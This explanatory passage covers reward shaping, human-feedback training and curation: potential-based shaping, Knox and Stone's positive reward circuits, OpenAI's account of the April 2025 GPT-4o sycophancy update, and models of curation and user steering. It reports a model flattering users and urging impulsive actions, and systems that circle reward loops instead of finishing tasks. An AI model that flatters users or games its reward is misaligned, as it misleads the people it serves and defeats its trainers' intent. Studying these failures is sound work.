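In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of added reward never causes this problem. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the theorem. The trainer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With this addition, the policies that were best under the task reward remain the best, whatever the environment is like.

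The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path. Over the first three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted total is

[δΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + δ[δΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + δ²[δΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term δΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does δ²Φ(s₂). Only δ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which applies the theorem to training robots, writes out the same cancellation for a path of any length T, which leaves

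δᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If δ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. For tasks that end, the trainer can set the potential of every final state to zero so that the first term cannot make one ending worth more than another.

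To give a bonus of 2 on the first step of the loop using this form, the trainer assigns a potential of 2/0.95, or about 2.11, to the state that step leads to, and zero to every other state. The next step leaves that state, which subtracts 2.11 from the system's reward. Discounted by one step, this penalty is exactly 2, so a lap earns nothing overall. The bonus still guides the system towards that state early in training, but the system gains nothing by returning to collect it again.

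*Calculus on MDPs* reports that Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that potential shaping is the only added reward that preserves the best policies in every environment. Other added rewards can still be harmless in a particular case. In the loop example, a bonus of 1 does no damage with a discount factor of 0.95, but it sends the system into the loop with a factor of 0.99.

### Why ordinary approval does not have this form

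A trainer who approves of a step would have to withdraw that approval when the system moves on, taking back more than they gave to make up for the delay. People do not normally give feedback this way. Their approval also depends on what the system did, whereas a potential depends only on the state it reached.

Knox and Stone (2014) observed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that people who train systems by reward tend to give more positive than negative feedback. They studied systems that learn a model of the trainer's reward and have no other reward to follow. In tasks that end at a goal, generous feedback created "positive circuits", loops with a positive total reward. A system that values future reward can then get more reward by staying in a circuit than by finishing the task.

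Suppose a trainer wants a system to reach a goal three steps away, and the system discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. The trainer gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0.2 for each harmless step elsewhere. Going to the goal earns 1 + 0.95 + 0.90, or about 2.85, and then the rewards stop. Wandering earns 0.2 per step indefinitely, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4. The total reward is therefore higher for wandering, even though the trainer ranked every step correctly. The way a system adds up feedback can create conflict in training, as can mistaken beliefs and hidden goals.

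Knox and Stone separate the *task objective*, which the trainer has in mind, from the *learning objective*, which the system maximises. They recommend changing the learning objective to suit the way people give rewards. One option is a discount factor of zero, which makes the system consider only the next reward. In the example, it would take the reward of 1 and head for the goal. Earlier projects had already discounted future rewards heavily, apparently without identifying the pattern. Factors below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward, but several projects with human trainers used 0.7 or 0.75. Another used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward a second later counted for about 13% of its full value.

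Another option is to let the task continue after the goal. If the system returns to the start and keeps earning 1 per step, the direct route is worth 20 and wandering is still worth 4. In user studies, Knox and Stone found that this change reduced and sometimes removed the problem, which let systems learn successfully while taking future reward into account. The change was less reliable when the system updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, and generous feedback then caused problems even in continuing tasks.

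A person's feedback can also be converted into the potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward that depends on the current state and action. But in 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can still change the best policy. They instead shrink the added reward during training until it has no effect at the end. πBO protects a search in the same way, by gradually reducing the influence of the expert's belief.

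The trainer's standards can also change as the system improves. The classical theorem covers a fixed potential, and later work extends it to potentials that change over time, but Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning. Fading out the human signal also requires a task reward good enough to train on once that signal is gone, and chatbot developers often don't have one.

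### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights influence the model's behaviour, as the trust weight influences a search.

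The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour more agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

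The two-region example suggests how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the primary reward is 0.4 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.25 to the flattering answer's reward. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.15, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem. These numbers are hypothetical, but OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually.

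The tests before release mostly gave good results. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked fine, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used. If flattering answers earn more thumbs-ups, they raise both the reward in training and the score in the test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

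The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce them. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user metrics look good. It also planned to offer users an optional trial phase and to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

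This account does not establish that the thumbs ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It reports no comparison between models trained with and without the new reward, and does not give the reward weights or the share of ratings that favoured agreeable answers. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw it make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The account is good evidence that a model can pass tests based on user approval while behaving in ways its developers reject, but much weaker evidence about how much conflicting feedback it takes to cause this.

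### Training without a measured objective

A docking program's scores do not depend on the chemist's opinion, so a search can use them to correct bad advice. Training often has no such independent score. A developer can check a chatbot's answer to an arithmetic problem, but has no instrument to measure whether the chatbot was right to encourage someone to leave their job. If the developer removes one human signal, the remaining signals are often other people's judgements or models trained on those judgements.

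The difference affects most of the protections against misleading advice. A no-harm guarantee compares a search that receives advice with one that doesn't, but a model trained to please people has no useful version without human judgement. The developer also can't simply report the best measured result, as a search can. OpenAI describes its standard evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, and they could be wrong in the same direction as the reward.

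An independent check can still help if it measures something the reward leaves out. In the GPT-4o case, the closest thing to such a check was the expert testers, who were uneasy about the model even though the user metrics were favourable. Such a disagreement gives a developer a reason to investigate before release, though it does not show which signal is right.

### When curated data lowers alignment

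Human preferences also influence training when people select which of a model's outputs will train its next version. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study this process, which they call curation, in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. They use a generalised Bradley-Terry model to describe how users choose among several outputs, and define *alignment* as the average score that the users' reward function gives to the trained model's outputs.

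Ferbach and colleagues found that curation steadily improves alignment when one model trains on its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues later considered two models that also train on each other's outputs, as can happen when developers collect text or images from the web. If the two models' users want different things, a model can receive data selected by the other model's users, which pulls it away from what its own users want.

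Their condition compares directions. Let g be the change in the model that would raise alignment fastest, and a the change that curated data produce by themselves. Because the models feed each other, the first change affects the second model, which affects the first again. A matrix S describes the combined effect once both have settled. If h is the share of curated data, a small increase in h changes alignment at the rate

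⟨g, S a⟩ / (1 − h)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when two directions are more than 90° apart. More curation lowers alignment when the push from the curated data, after passing through both models, is more than 90° from g. This can happen even if a points the right way.

In the paper's example, g is (1, 0) and a is (1, −1), 45° apart. A model on its own would improve, but the interaction turns a into (−0.5, −2.5), whose first component is negative, so curation makes alignment worse. Zhang and colleagues also derive a condition under which curation must help, which a would meet here only if it were within about 4° of g.

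The formula assumes that the two models settle, but in this example they never do under repeated training if each fits the other's latest output exactly, as in the paper's own simulations. One part of the difference from the settled state grows by about 64% with every exchange. The reversal does not depend on this instability. Replacing the image model's response with a clockwise rotation of about 26° and a shrinkage of 10% makes the models settle, and more curation still lowers alignment. In a separate 24-dimensional simulation with strong interaction, extra curation of one model lowered the other's alignment, although the initial push was in a helpful direction.

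Zhang and colleagues then tested conflicting preferences with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One set of simulated users preferred warm colours and the other cool ones. Each training round used 8,000 images, half of them real and half curated. The researchers added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, raising its curated share from 50% to 60%, and repeated this at six levels of exchange between the models.

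Half the training data were real and half were generated. The extra curation improved the warm model's alignment when at most 30% of its generated data (15% of the total) came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting with a larger share. The cool model's alignment fell to near or below zero in settings where at least 40% of its generated data (20% of the total) came from the warm model. When both models depended heavily on each other's data, both had low alignment and extra curation had little effect.

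These percentages are not general thresholds, because the experiment used a formula based on hue in place of users and tested only six settings, which also differed in how much each model depended on the other. The experiment does show that adding more feedback can go from helpful to harmful as the share of conflicting data grows. In the theory, real data limit the damage. Above a minimum share of real data, alignment differs from what training only on real data would produce by an amount at most proportional to the share of generated data.

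The paper's test with language models used two small models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained entirely on data from the other's task, and its score on its own task hardly changed. The test therefore shows little transfer between two kinds of text, and it cannot be used to estimate what share of conflicting preferences would change a chatbot.

### How much effort users need

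Users may also send a signal that conflicts with what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to turn off. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep playing the singer. A therapy chatbot that maximises conversation time might similarly keep offering reassurance, even if this delays the user's progress.

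In Shirali's model, the user makes a considered decision about whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they spend on it. Suppose the tempting item holds a user for 20 minutes and the worthwhile one for 10. If the user always accepts both, the algorithm gets more time by offering the tempting one. For the worthwhile item to get more time, the user has to accept the tempting one less than half the time, so that it averages less than 10 minutes per offer.

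Other users affect how well this works. Suppose the algorithm considers only the next item, and a share p of users always refuses the tempting item while everyone else accepts both. The tempting item then brings in 20(1 − p) minutes on average and the worthwhile one 10, so the default changes to the worthwhile item when p reaches one half. If the users who accept the tempting item also refuse the worthwhile one, p has to reach two thirds.

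A user in too small a minority has to steer the algorithm individually. Let the worthwhile item be worth r(b) to the user and the tempting one r(a). Accepting the tempting item every time is worth r(a)/(1 − δ), where δ is now the user's own discount factor. Refusing it once earns nothing at first, but the algorithm learns what the user wants and offers the worthwhile item from then on, which is worth δr(b)/(1 − δ). Refusing is better if δ exceeds r(a)/r(b), or equivalently if

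1 / (1 − δ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

The left side is the user's *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future interactions they take into account. A user with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the tempting item, and the algorithm's objective prevails.

Shirali also considers a button that lets the user signal disinterest at a small loss of utility. The user can then enjoy some of the tempting item and still tell the algorithm to offer something else. The table gives the horizon needed if the worthwhile item is worth 1, the tempting item holds the user twice as long, and pressing the button reduces utility by 0.05.

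| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 55.5 |

Users need the most foresight when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when each wrong choice loses them the least, but the losses add up. With a tempting item worth 0.9, a user who looks only five interactions ahead loses 0.1 per interaction, or 10 over 100 interactions. With the button, looking just over six interactions ahead would be enough to avoid most of that loss.

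The result is theoretical, and real users may find steering harder. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how different users behave. The button also helps only if users press it based on considered judgement. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are explicit signals too, but a user can give one right after reading a flattering reply, so the rating may reflect the same impulse that keeps the conversation going.
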